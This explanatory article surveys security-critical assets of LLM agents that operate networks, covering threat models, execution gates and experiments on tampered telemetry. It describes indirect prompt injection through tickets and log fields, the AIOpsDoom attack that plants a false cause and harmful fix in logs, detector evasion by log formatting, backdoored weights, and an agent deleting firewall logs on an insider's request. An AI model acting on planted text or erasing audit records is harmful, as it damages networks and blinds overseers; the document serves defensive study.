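# Identifying and ranking the security-critical assets of LLM agents that operate networks

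## What a network operations agent reads, stores and changes

A network operations agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) reads network data, chooses tools, and proposes or makes changes to network equipment. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text, and by itself it can only produce more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding software that passes its output to tools, such as a log search or an interface that edits a router, and returns each result to the model so that it can choose the next step.

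*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes daily network operations as a dense layer of measurements, tickets, written procedures and dashboards that has grown faster than the teams who maintain it. An agent can search this layer and act on what it finds, so anyone who can alter one part of it gains some influence over the network. Network operators, such as internet providers, mobile carriers and companies with large private networks, therefore have to decide which parts to protect first.

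### Routers, access lists and BGP

A router connects networks and forwards packets, the small units into which computers divide the data they send. It looks up each packet's destination address in a table and sends the packet to the next device on the way. The table depends on the router's configuration, which is the settings engineers have written for it, and on messages exchanged with other routers.

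An access list is an ordered set of rules that filters traffic on a device. *YANG Data Model for Network Access Control Lists (ACLs)* (Jethanandani, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) defines each rule as a test, for example on the source address or port number, paired with an action such as forwarding, dropping or logging the packet. The router applies the first rule that matches and ignores everything below it, so a correct "permit" placed below a broad "deny" has no effect. Engineers can attach an access list to a network interface, a routing protocol, or the login sessions they use to administer the router. A bad rule on the login sessions can lock out the engineers who would fix it.

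The internet is a collection of autonomous systems, each a network or group of networks under one operator's routing policy. They learn routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). According to *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006), the protocol's primary function is to exchange reachability information, including the list of autonomous systems that information has crossed. The BGP settings on a provider's routers determine which routes it accepts from its neighbours and which it announces to them. Bilal and colleagues cite empirical work in which minor BGP policy errors spread and had system-wide effects.

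### How software changes a device

The simplest way to manage a network device is through the command line, where an engineer or a script logs in over an encrypted connection and enters commands. Because people use the same command line, it is more complex and less predictable for programs, according to Netconf Central's unofficial guide, *Network Configuration Protocol*. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011) specifies NETCONF, a protocol that replaces typed commands with structured requests. A program asks for part of the configuration or sends an edit, and the device returns data, an acknowledgement or an error.

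YANG is a language for describing which settings a device has and which values they may take; the access-list definition above is a YANG model. gNMI is another management interface. Its requests are typed, so software can check a request's form before the device acts on it. A controller is a central program that manages many routers at once. Its login needs more protection than any single router's, because it gives access to every device the controller manages.

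A NETCONF device always has a running configuration, the one in effect. Some devices also keep a startup configuration, which they load when they boot, and a candidate configuration, a draft that software can edit without affecting live traffic. The software sends a commit to make the draft the running configuration.

### The example provider and its eight assets

In a fictional example, a regional provider with 200 routers uses an agent that reads router logs and interface counters (running totals of packets and errors on each port) and searches tickets and runbooks (written procedures for known problems). The agent can also change access lists and BGP settings through a change interface, and an engineer on duty approves each change.

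An asset is something whose disclosure, alteration or loss would cause harm. The provider's agent has eight:

- Configuration state: the settings running on the 200 routers, the intended settings against which the provider checks them, and the inventory and topology data that record which routers exist and how they connect.
- Telemetry: the logs, metrics, traces and flow records that report what the network is doing. For this agent, that means mostly router logs and interface counters.
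- Retrieval sources: documents the agent searches and reads while working, such as tickets, runbooks, chat messages and past incident reports.
- Prompts and memory: the provider's standing instructions to the model, and the notes that the agent keeps during a task or between tasks.
- Model weights: the learned numbers that determine the model's output.
- Credentials and tool permissions: the keys with which the agent reaches its tools, and the rules on what it may do with them.
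- Approval and policy records: an approval record is the entry in a trusted change-management system that says which change is allowed, on which device and when. A policy record holds a standing rule, for example that nobody changes BGP settings during the day.
- Audit logs and rollback copies: the history of what the agent did, and saved configurations that engineers can restore.

An entry point is where an attacker gets in, and a control is what protects an asset. At this provider, the ticket database is an asset, and the web form where customers describe their faults is an entry point to it. One control is the execution gate, a check outside the model that decides whether a proposed action may run. The distinction matters because a provider can secure a web form against break-ins and still let any customer submit text that the agent reads.

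Security engineers describe damage to an asset as a loss of confidentiality (only authorized people can read it), integrity (nobody has altered it without authority) or availability (it is there when someone needs it). The resulting damage to the provider and its customers is disruption (lost or degraded service), policy violation (a change or access that the rules forbid) or data leakage.

The two sets of terms do not correspond one to one. An attacker who alters an access list damages its integrity, but the result may be leakage if the new rule lets an outsider reach a customer database. Losing a rollback copy is an availability problem, but it does no harm until a bad change has to be undone. Bilal and colleagues hold that integrity failures often matter more than confidentiality failures in operations, because an agent that reasons correctly from false evidence will still act wrongly.

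### One task, from alert to rollback

Suppose a business customer moves its mail servers to new addresses, and router 47 starts dropping their traffic. A monitoring system raises an alert. The agent queries the router's logs and counters and finds a "deny" rule whose count of matched packets is climbing. It searches past tickets and finds the customer's notice of the move, along with a runbook with advice to add a "permit" rule above the general "deny". It drafts that one-line change to the access list on router 47 and submits it for approval.

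*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) describes an agent in this position as coordinating a bounded workflow without granting itself authority to change the network. The engineer grants that authority by approving the draft after comparing it with the ticket. The change-management system records the approval, and the execution gate checks the proposed action against that record before the change interface applies it to the router.

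Enns and colleagues set out a suitable sequence for making the change. The software locks the configuration so that nobody else can edit it at the same time, and saves a checkpoint of the running configuration. It loads the new rule into the candidate configuration, has the device validate it, and then sends a confirmed commit, which applies the change with a timer. The router returns to its earlier configuration if it reboots or if no second, confirming commit arrives before the timer runs out (600 seconds by default). It also does so if the session that sent the change ends early, unless the software set the pending change to outlast the session.

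During those ten minutes the agent checks whether mail is flowing. If it is, the agent confirms the change, saves it to the startup configuration where the device has one, and releases the lock. If it is not, the agent cancels the change or lets the timer expire, and the checkpoint remains as a second way to restore the earlier configuration.

| Step | Assets read | Assets written |
|---|---|---|
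| Alert | Telemetry | Prompts and memory (the alert enters the agent's notes) |
| Log query | Telemetry; configuration state | Prompts and memory |
| Runbook search | Retrieval sources | Prompts and memory |
| Proposed change | Configuration state; prompts and memory | Retrieval sources (the draft goes into the ticket) |
| Approval | Policy records; retrieval sources | Approval records |
| Execution | Approval and policy records | Rollback copies; configuration state |
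| Check | Telemetry; configuration state | Configuration state (the confirmation); retrieval sources (the closing note) |
| Rollback, if needed | Rollback copies | Configuration state |

Three assets apply to the whole table. The agent uses the model weights whenever the model produces output, and the task never changes them. It uses credentials for every tool call, and every call should add an entry to the audit log.

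The agent reads telemetry at the start and again when it checks the change, so someone who falsifies the counters can both prompt a change and make it appear to have worked. The agent then sends the confirming commit, which cancels the router's automatic rollback. The rollback timer protects well against a change that cuts off the router, but not against a harmful change that leaves the connection up and the counters looking healthy. The agent will also find its closing note in a later search and may treat its own earlier mistake as precedent.

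Bilal and colleagues formalise the loop. The network has a true state xₜ at time t, which nobody sees directly. Tools return observations oₜ that depend on that state, written oₜ ~ O(oₜ | xₜ), and an action aₜ moves the network to its next state, xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ). An attacker who corrupts oₜ can therefore change what the agent does without changing the network. The paper also defines a mismatch, Δₜ = d(desired state, realised state), where d measures how far the network's behaviour is from what the operator intended. Good operation reduces Δₜ. But an attacker who edits the intended settings raises Δₜ while every router is working correctly, and an agent trying to reduce it would then misconfigure healthy routers. The intended settings therefore belong to configuration state as much as the live ones do.

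The mail-server change touches one router. Blast radius is the number of devices, services and users that one wrong action can affect, and it grows quickly when a change must go to many devices. Enns and colleagues call full all-or-nothing changes across several devices "prohibitively expensive" and instead aim to make the periods when a failure can occur shorter and fewer. Software locks, validates and checkpoints every device before changing any, and restores the ones it has changed if a step fails. A provider that pushes a BGP change to all 200 routers this way needs 200 sound rollback copies.

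### The autonomy ladder

How much harm a corrupted asset can do depends on what the agent has permission to do. Bilal and colleagues sort agents into levels and define each level k as a triple, Aₖ = (read tools, write tools, gates). The gates are checks that the agent cannot bypass. Many of them test invariants, which are properties that must always hold, such as customer traffic never reaching the routers' management addresses. Bilal and colleagues also divide writing into proposing a change and executing it, so an agent may be able to draft an edit that it cannot apply.

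| Rung | Read tools | Write tools | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, retrieval, summaries | None | Redaction of secrets, source citations, rate limits |
| Analyst | The same, plus diagnosis tools and telemetry queries | None that run unsupervised | Citations to tool output, rules for stopping, escalation to a person |
| Planner–executor | As for the analyst | Drafting changes; executing a limited set of approved actions | Checks on policy and invariants, rollback readiness |
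| Closed-loop controller | Continuous monitoring | Executing changes within a narrow envelope | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, periodic audits |

For example, a runbook might contain an outdated instruction to remove a "deny" rule that now protects a customer. A copilot repeats the instruction in a summary, where an engineer may notice the error. An analyst may base a diagnosis on it. A planner–executor, such as the example provider's agent, turns it into a ready-made change, and only the approval and the gate can then keep it from reaching the router. A closed-loop controller could apply the change without anyone reviewing it, unless its limits rule out the action. With more autonomous agents, fewer people read the instruction before it takes effect.

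Bilal and colleagues state as a design rule that autonomy raises the severity of failures, though they say the rule is qualitative and that nobody has measured it. It holds better for disruption than for data leakage. Operational data often contains passwords, customer identifiers and details of the network's design, and a copilot with no write tools can still disclose them in an answer. Rollback copies hardly matter for a copilot, since it changes nothing.

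Most of the evidence comes from systems with intermediate autonomy. The survey covers literature up to 28 August 2026 and includes 13 operational systems, of which one is a copilot, seven are analysts and five are planner–executors. It found no system that demonstrates broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. None of the five planner–executors had been evaluated on the complete chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback.

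### The confused deputy

An agent's write access also gives an indirect route to attackers who could never log in to a router themselves. This pattern is older than LLMs. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there, though the request would have failed under the user's own authority.

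Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, which it could not keep apart. Adding rules about which files a program could open did not help, and the last time he wrote out the conditions, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and they could not give it one for the billing file unless they had a right to that file.

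The provider's agent is in the same position as the compiler. A customer can open a ticket but cannot change a router, while the agent reads tickets and can change routers. An attacker who writes a ticket that steers the agent into opening an access list uses the agent's credentials without having to steal them. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads steer what it does. An LLM is harder to protect from this than the compiler was. The compiler received the file name in a field meant for file names, whereas the model receives both the provider's instructions and a stranger's ticket as text.

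An approval record can partly serve as a capability in Hardy's sense. It names the change, the device and the time, and it comes from a source other than the ticket, so a request in the ticket does not authorise the change. This holds only if the agent cannot write approval records and the approving engineer has independent grounds for saying yes. An engineer who reads only the agent's summary of a hostile ticket is relying on the attacker's account of the request. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* observes that such attacks look like normal incident response that happens to go wrong.

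## How threat models identify the assets

A threat model describes what needs protection, who might attack it, and how. Security engineers build one from a system's design and known attacks, so a provider can have one before its agent handles any alerts. The list of eight assets comes from this kind of analysis. Researchers and public bodies have published other lists, which overlap with it and in places contradict each other.

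### Starting from assets or from attacks

Many frameworks sort threats by type of attack. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that a designer cannot tell from the type of an attack where to put the defence. Chu gives the example of two attacks that are both labelled "adversarial inputs". One makes tiny changes to the numbers a model converts text into, and the defence against it belongs in the model. The other plants a document that corrupts the agent's memory, and the defence belongs in the software that manages the memory.

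*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) adds a practical objection to starting from attacks. The defender has to trace each attack, step by step, through the whole product. This also requires seeing into every part of the product, which a provider that rents its model from a supplier cannot do.

Some threat models start from the assets. An asset can be valuable in itself, or because it protects or gives access to another asset. An encrypted customer file is valuable in itself, and its key is valuable because a thief needs it to read the file.

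Defenders first list the assets at each stage of the system's life and record what control or visibility an attacker could gain over each one. For a component from outside, such as a rented model, they write down an assumption and the reason for it, for example the supplier's reputation or records of how the supplier made the model. They then break each known attack down into the capabilities it requires, and the attack is in scope if the attacker could obtain all of them. They can check a newly published attack against the same record without analysing the product again.

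A backdoor attack, which trains a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears, illustrates the second phase. The attacker must be able both to add to the training data and to put the trigger into a later input.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish nine attacker capabilities. Four are degrees of reading: the attacker sees the whole asset, sees part of it, infers its contents from side effects, or observes how often the system uses it. Four are degrees of writing: the attacker makes any change, makes limited changes, influences the asset indirectly, or contributes to it by adding data without being able to read the rest. The ninth is preventing users from accessing the asset.

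Contributing is the capability that matters most for the example provider. A customer using a web form cannot read the agent's other inputs but controls every word of one ticket, which the model then reads. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this capability "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI", because indirect prompt injection requires no other capability.

Their eight asset types are inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, validation criteria, validation results, and training settings. This list suits a company that builds models better than a network operator. They rate the dataset as the most critical asset of any AI system, but an operator that rents a model has no training data to protect. Credentials are not among the eight types and appear only in a worked example about a coding agent that may hold logins to a private software registry. A network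 operator can use their method but should draw up its own list of assets.

### Three assets and four trust zones

Bilal and colleagues start from what an operations team needs in order to work. Besides the confidentiality of secrets in logs and tickets, they name three primary assets:

- Integrity of operational truth: whether the team's picture of what is happening is correct.
- Integrity of changes: whether the team knows what somebody applied, where, and why.
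- Availability of the workflow: whether the staff on call can still diagnose problems and act.

Each of these is a property that depends on several of the provider's eight assets. When router 47 drops the customer's mail, the operational truth consists of the counters, the log lines, the customer's notice and the intended configuration, and an error in any of them could mislead the agent. The third property is easy to overlook, but an attacker could violate it by planting a document that makes the agent refuse every request. The provider would then lose its usual way of handling faults, even though all 200 routers kept working. The three properties are useful for checking whether a longer list of assets has gaps, but an engineer cannot use them to decide which server to secure.

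Bilal and colleagues describe an attacker by three sets: capabilities, goals, and the surfaces the attacker can reach. They then divide the system into four zones according to trust:

1. Untrusted inputs: tickets, external documents, chat transcripts, and log lines that users can influence.
2. Semi-trusted evidence stores: internal runbooks, reviews of past incidents, and baselines of normal behaviour. These are valuable, but they may be out of date or someone may have tampered with them.
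3. Privileged tools: interfaces for changing devices, controllers, restart commands, and actions in the ticket system.
4. Verification and governance: automated policy rules, validators, simulators, approvals, and audit records that reveal tampering.

Some of the eight assets span more than one zone, and others belong to none. Retrieval sources fall into two zones, since anyone with a web form can write a ticket, while staff write runbooks. Text also moves between zones. The agent uses a privileged tool to write its closing note into a ticket, and if an engineer later copies that note into a runbook, text that began as a stranger's complaint becomes semi-trusted evidence. Model weights, prompts and memory are outside all four zones, although the agent's notes may contain text from every zone.

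The one firm requirement is that the model must not be able to bypass the fourth zone. Bilal and colleagues write the execution gate as a function that equals 1, and lets the action run, only when three tests succeed:

g(a, E, Π) = 1 if Π(a) = 1 and I(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1; otherwise 0.

Here a is the proposed action, Π the access and change policy, x ⊕ a the network's state after the change, I the check on invariants, and E the evidence the agent collected. For the mail-server change, the gate would check whether policy allows this edit to router 47, whether customer traffic would still be unable to reach the management addresses, and whether the log lines and counters have a known origin and agree with each other. Because of the third check, a gate outside the model still depends on telemetry. Bilal and colleagues accept that the gate is no more reliable than its policy, invariant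 and integrity checks.

### Lists for general-purpose agents

Other lists come from researchers who build security software for agents of any kind. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a protective layer for agents that run on the OpenClaw software and names five classes of asset: hidden control context (mainly the standing instructions), the privilege to run tools, local configuration and control files, secrets, and security telemetry. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that checks permissions before an agent acts and lists six assets: local files, credentials, memory and session state, external services the agent can reach, the integrity of tool outputs, and audit logs.

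| Asset at the provider | Bilal and colleagues | Li | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration state | Part of integrity of changes | Only the agent software's own control files | Local configuration files; routers only as external services |
| Telemetry | Part of operational truth | None | Integrity of tool outputs |
| Retrieval sources | Part of operational truth | None; a channel for attacks | Local documents; integrity of tool outputs |
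| Prompts and memory | None | Hidden control context | Memory and session state |
| Model weights | None | None | None |
| Credentials and tool permissions | Secrets in logs and tickets; privileged tools as a zone | Secrets; privilege to run tools | Credentials and other secrets |
| Approval and policy records | Fourth zone | Policy state, under security telemetry | None |
| Audit logs and rollback copies | Audit in the fourth zone | Audit records, under security telemetry | Audit logs |

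The shared terms are misleading because Li's "local configuration" means the files that control the agent's own software, and "security telemetry" means audit records and policy state. An operator that checked off the five classes by name would believe it had covered configuration and telemetry without having looked at any routers. Li and Jin and colleagues were considering an agent that works mostly on one computer, where the damage is to files and secrets, so the network appears in their lists at most as something the agent reaches through a tool.

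*Agent libOS* (2026), on a runtime that controls what agents may do, lists finite resource budgets, which an operator might miss, among the protected assets. At the provider, a flood of false alerts could use up the agent's allowance of model calls and delay the response to a real fault. The eight-asset list includes that allowance under tool permissions.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines a trusted computing base as the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. The base contains the model weights and standing instructions, the software that runs tools, the store of secrets, and the index the agent uses to search private documents. An attacker who edits the index changes what the agent finds without altering the tickets and runbooks themselves, so the index belongs with the retrieval sources.

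### What public bodies ask operators to list

In joint guidance on agentic AI, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom ask organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, a registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions. The agent registry ties each agent's identity to authorised roles. Operators should periodically compare it with the agents actually running and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it.

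These inventories cover what runs and what it may call, so they would include the provider's agent, its keys and its change interface. They would leave out the tickets, counters, notes and rollback copies, because the agencies do not ask for an inventory of the information an agent relies on. The agencies do recommend logging which tools an agent used and what it retrieved, and a provider could build the missing inventory from that log. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a BGP change on a provider's routers is hard to describe that way.

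The O-RAN Alliance writes specifications for open radio access networks, the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. Its *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* has a chapter on roles, assumptions and assets, and includes a statement of compatibility with the assets and threats defined by 3GPP, which writes the main mobile standards. ETSI, a European standards body, published its edition under the same title in 2025.

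An LLM agent could enter such a network as an application on one of its controllers. The O-RAN Alliance (2025) distinguishes rApps, which run in the slower controller, from xApps, which run in the near-real-time one. A mobile operator can therefore take its list of network assets from the alliance's threat model. An inventory of radio components may not cover an agent's prompts, memory or retrieved documents, so the operator would need to add any that are missing.

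### Identifying the assets in six steps

The following procedure combines the asset-first method with the questions prompted by the other lists. A provider can carry it out with its network engineers and the people who run the agent.

1. Trace a task from start to finish. The mail-server change is one such task. The provider should also trace a BGP change, a diagnosis that changes nothing, and a change that fails, so that the trace includes the rollback copies.
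2. List everything the agent reads, stores or writes on the way, including copies such as a search index. The mail-server task gives nineteen entries.
3. Record who can write to each entry, directly or through something else, as customers do to the ticket database through the web form.
4. Ask what would follow if someone disclosed each entry, altered it, or made it unavailable. An entry that leads to no harm in any of these cases is not an asset.
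5. Merge entries that lead to similar harms and need similar protection, and note where their writers differ.
6. Check for shared dependencies. If one administrator account controls both the change-management system and the audit log, whoever steals it can forge an approval and delete the trace.

The next table shows the result of the first five steps for the mail-server task. The third column leaves out the system administrators, who can write to nearly everything.

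| Asset after merging | Entries from the task | Who can write to them |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration state | Router 47's running settings, intended settings, inventory, topology data | Network engineers; the agent, through the change interface |
| Telemetry | Alert, router logs, interface counters | Routers and the monitoring system; indirectly, anyone who sends traffic |
| Retrieval sources | Customer's ticket, runbook | Customers (tickets); staff (both); the agent (drafts and closing notes) |
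| Prompts and memory | Standing instructions, the agent's notes | Staff (instructions); the agent (notes), and through it anyone whose text it reads |
| Model weights | The model | The model's supplier |
| Credentials and tool permissions | Controller login, ticket-system key, list of permitted tools | Nobody else |
| Approval and policy records | Approval for this change, standing rules | Engineers on duty (approvals); managers (rules) |
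| Audit logs and rollback copies | Log of the task, checkpoint | Logging and change software |

Customers and other outsiders can influence three of the eight assets: telemetry, retrieval sources, and the agent's memory, which they reach through what the agent reads. An outsider can get to the other five only by first breaking in or by steering a person or system that already has access, most likely the agent.

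Step 5 needs judgement. Running and intended settings have different writers but form one asset, because a false value in either produces the same wrong repair. It is less clear that tickets and runbooks form one asset. They stay together here because the agent searches them the same way, but the provider should not trust them equally.

### Eight assets and three harms

The next table gives the answers to step 4. Each cell shows one path from compromising an asset to a harm, though most cells could hold several.

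| Asset | Disruption | Policy violation | Data leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration state | Someone alters the intended BGP settings, and the agent "repairs" healthy routers | A false inventory entry marks a protected router as a test device, and the agent edits it | An altered access list opens a customer database to outsiders |
| Telemetry | False error counts lead the agent to shut down a working link | False healthy readings hide a forbidden change from the check meant to catch it | Stolen flow records show which customers communicate with whom |
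| Retrieval sources | An altered runbook tells the agent to remove a rule that a service needs | A hostile ticket steers the agent into opening access that the rules forbid | A search returns another customer's ticket with a password in it |
| Prompts and memory | A false note from an earlier task leads the agent to repeat a harmful fix | Someone removes the instruction to respect change hours | The agent keeps a password in its notes and repeats it in a later task |
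| Model weights | A tampered model proposes a damaging change when a trigger appears | A tampered model skips policy lookups for certain devices | An outsider extracts ticket text from a stolen model that the supplier tuned on the provider's data |
| Credentials and tool permissions | A thief uses the controller login to change all 200 routers | Permissions meant for access lists also let the agent edit BGP | A thief reads every ticket with the agent's key |
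| Approval and policy records | The approval system fails, and the gate blocks an urgent repair | A forged approval lets an unauthorised change through the gate | A stolen change calendar shows when each router will be out of service |
| Audit logs and rollback copies | A missing checkpoint prolongs the outage after a bad change | Deleted log entries conceal a forbidden change | Logged tool output contains customer data |

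All 24 cells have a plausible path, so counting the harms each asset can cause would rank all eight equally. But some paths have more steps than others. A thief with the controller login needs no help from the agent, while a hostile ticket causes damage only if the model follows it, the engineer on duty approves the draft, and the gate finds nothing wrong.

The last column also shows that several assets can leak the same information. A customer's password may be in a ticket, in the agent's notes and in the audit log, and protecting one copy doesn't protect the others. Bilal and colleagues recommend removing secrets before the model reads the data, because a filter on the model's answers acts after the model has processed them. They also advise against persistent memory by default, so that the agent doesn't carry information from one incident to the next. At the provider, that would prevent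 leaks through the notes, but not through the ticket or the audit log.

### Where the lists disagree

Published threat models differ most on telemetry. Jin and colleagues count the integrity of tool outputs as an asset, which would include the result of a log query. Li does not list this asset and treats text returned by tools as a channel for attacks. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of agents that defend networks, lists the telemetry source as a trusted component and excludes compromised logs from its scope, though it allows that an attacker can shape the evidence through ordinary traffic. Its enforcement check requires every target in an agent's report to appear in that session's telemetry, which stops the agent from acting on a device it has made up. A target that appears only in falsified telemetry would still pass the check.

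Telemetry is both an entry point and an asset, and each role calls for a different control. As an entry point, it can carry text that an outsider chose, such as the user name typed in a failed login, so the provider needs to keep the model from treating data as instructions. As an asset, it has to be accurate. A filter for hostile instructions would miss a false counter, which contains no text, so the provider would need a second, independent measurement to notice it. A provider that treats telemetry only as an entry point would add only the first control.

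Audit logs are similarly hard to classify, because they look like a control. Li and Jin and colleagues list them as assets, whereas Bilal and colleagues put them in the fourth zone beside the validators. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a runtime defence for agents, includes the evidence store and the approval state in the trusted computing base. These positions are compatible, because a control becomes an asset once the provider relies on it.

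Bilal and colleagues specify the minimum audit record: the policy version, the evidence the agent retrieved and its origin, each tool call with its arguments and results, the proposed and executed changes, and the checks that permitted the action. This record reveals a good deal about the network, and anyone who can edit it can hide a change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore recommend isolating agents where they cannot write to logs and requiring human approval before any log is deleted. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The gateway or the tool should write the audit entry, since a compromised agent could leave things out of its own log.

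Three of the lists omit model weights, mainly because their threat models exclude certain attacks on the model. Li excludes model poisoning, and Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on training and theft of the model. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), on agents that run computing infrastructure, excludes poisoned weights and places the model's supplier outside the trust boundary. These exclusions don't show that weights are safe. For a provider that rents its model, the approach of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues is more useful, which is to keep the weights on the list and write down why the provider trusts the supplier.

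### What analysis leaves open

A threat model shows that an attack path exists. The method of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sorts attacks into those in scope and those out of scope, but it doesn't estimate how often an in-scope attack would succeed. The provider therefore needs experiments with real models to distinguish a hostile ticket that works once in a thousand attempts from one that works every second time. The analysis also covers only the tasks that somebody thought to trace, so it may miss a login needed for an emergency procedure that the provider last used three years ago.

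The number of papers on a threat reflects what researchers chose to study, not how often the threat occurs. Chu sorted 116 papers by the layer of the agent they concern and by how long an attack takes to unfold, which gave 144 placements because some papers fit several categories. Only 6.3% of the placements were among the slower attacks on groups of cooperating agents, on outside tools and suppliers, and on governance, where Chu sees the most severe threats. One person did all the sorting, so the exact share is uncertain. Chu also found that none of the surveyed benchmarks measures attacks that build up over several sessions, such as altering a runbook weeks before the agent reads it.

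The gap is even wider for network operations. Bilal and colleagues found one evaluation, AIOpsDoom, that directly tests how manipulated telemetry affects an operations agent. Much of their other security evidence comes from general tool-using agents, and they do not treat it as an estimate of how safe a network agent would be in production.

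## Experiments on tampered telemetry

Bilal and colleagues found only one direct test of manipulated telemetry, an automated attack called AIOpsDoom. It targets agents that keep IT systems running, a use known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, built the attack to find out whether an outsider with no login and no knowledge of the agent could steer it through its logs. They tested it on web applications rather than routers, but the agents worked much as the example provider's agent does. They respond to an alert by querying logs and counters, settle on a cause, and propose a repair.

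### How an outsider gets text into the logs

Web applications log failed requests in detail so that engineers can find faults. When a visitor requests a page that does not exist, the server may record the address requested, the page the visitor came from and the name of the visitor's browser. The visitor's software supplies all three, so the visitor can put any text in them.

AIOpsDoom uses this in four steps:

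1. It collects public information about the target, such as the type and version of its web server. The attacker chooses a harmful change, for example going back to a software version with a known security hole. AIOpsDoom then writes a short text that gives a plausible cause for some errors and recommends the harmful change as the repair.
2. A crawler lists the places where the application accepts input. A fuzzer, which is a program that sends deliberately malformed requests, puts the text into every field it can alter. Many of the requests fail, and the application logs some of them with the text included.
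3. The failures set off an alert, which starts the agent. In the main experiments the alert came after more than 100 errors within 60 seconds.
4. The agent reads the logs and recommends or makes the harmful change, and the attacker exploits the weakness it creates.

Pasquini and colleagues followed one run query by query. The agent looked at four sets of metrics before it reached the planted text in the web server's log, and then looked at traces. It adopted both the false cause and the harmful repair. It also added the exact version number of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied and the agent had looked up itself. An engineer reviewing the proposal would have found correct internal details in it and might well have trusted the rest.

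### Results of the 180 trials

The experiments used three applications from AIOpsLab, a test suite for operations agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. Two types of agent were tested on each application. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash also supervises the workflow and takes account of its earlier failures. Each agent used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and in each trial the attacker pursued one of three harmful changes. Five repeats of each of the 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations gave 180 trials.

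| What varied | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet | 97% |
| | AstronomyShop | 92% |
| | HotelReservation | 82% |
| Agent | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful change | Add an attacker's software source | 88% |
| | Go back to a vulnerable version | 93% |
| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |
| All trials | | 90% |

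The 90% is the share of trials in which the agent arrived at the harmful remedy the attacker wanted. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the remedies matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand. At the example provider, the engineer on duty and the execution gate would still have to let the change through.

Pasquini and colleagues report 13 failures in 60 HotelReservation trials, which would be a success rate of 78%, but they give the rate as 82%. Eleven failures would give 82% and, with the two failures for SocialNet and five for AstronomyShop, the overall rate of exactly 90%. The discrepancy is too small to change any conclusion.

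The differences between applications come from what each one logs. HotelReservation gave the attacker only one place to put text, the web addresses recorded in its traces. Web software replaces spaces and many punctuation marks in an address with codes, which garbled the text, and the agent often ignored it. AstronomyShop produced only about 5 tainted entries for every 100 requests, compared with 75 in SocialNet, yet the attack succeeded 92% of the time because an agent needs to read only one tainted entry.

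GPT-4.1 more often noticed that the entries were malformed and that there was no reason for them to contain advice, but Flash agents on GPT-4.1 still adopted the harmful remedy in 82.2% of trials. Pasquini and colleagues also tested this combination with scheduled inspections instead of alerts, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs. They describe the goal of those runs as a return to a vulnerable version in their text, but list it as the added software source in their table.

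### Why injection detectors missed the text

Ordinary prompt injection did not work at all. Pasquini and colleagues took ten well-known phrases, most of which tell a model to drop its instructions or play a role without rules, and put each in front of the harmful remedy. They tried them on the easiest target, a ReAct agent on GPT-4o running SocialNet, with the model's external safeguards switched off. No attempt succeeded. In 53.6% of runs the agent recognised an attack, in 42.9% it ignored the text, and in the remaining 3.6% it ran out of steps. (These shares fit 28 runs, although ten phrases tried three times each should give 30.)

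The agent's task was to find a cause and a repair, and the successful text offered one of each instead of giving the model orders or trying to replace its task. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, in which the attacker plants an easy but wrong solution that an agent looking for one is likely to take.

Detectors, which are models trained to spot injected instructions, missed most of the planted texts. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel, a research system trained against attackers who adapt to it, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean lines. They missed planted texts because each examined one line at a time, and a line that explains a fault and suggests a fix looks like ordinary operational text.

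*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found that the surrounding log format also affects detection. Azure's detector caught 1 of 32 attack texts inside cloud logs and Google's caught none, but both recognised the same texts when Shah removed the timestamps, service names and other log formatting. Shah's attack texts contained commands to run, so this isn't quite the same attack. Still, a provider that tests a detector on bare attack phrases will overestimate how well the detector protects an agent that reads logs.

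### Later tests on other models and logs

Shah's experiment comes closest to testing the same weakness on newer models, though it does not repeat AIOpsDoom. Shah wrote 32 attack texts and 10 harmless ones into five kinds of cloud records, and gave eight models tools for reading the records and running commands. The test software intercepted every command before it ran. Each model saw each text five times, for a total of 160 attack trials per model.

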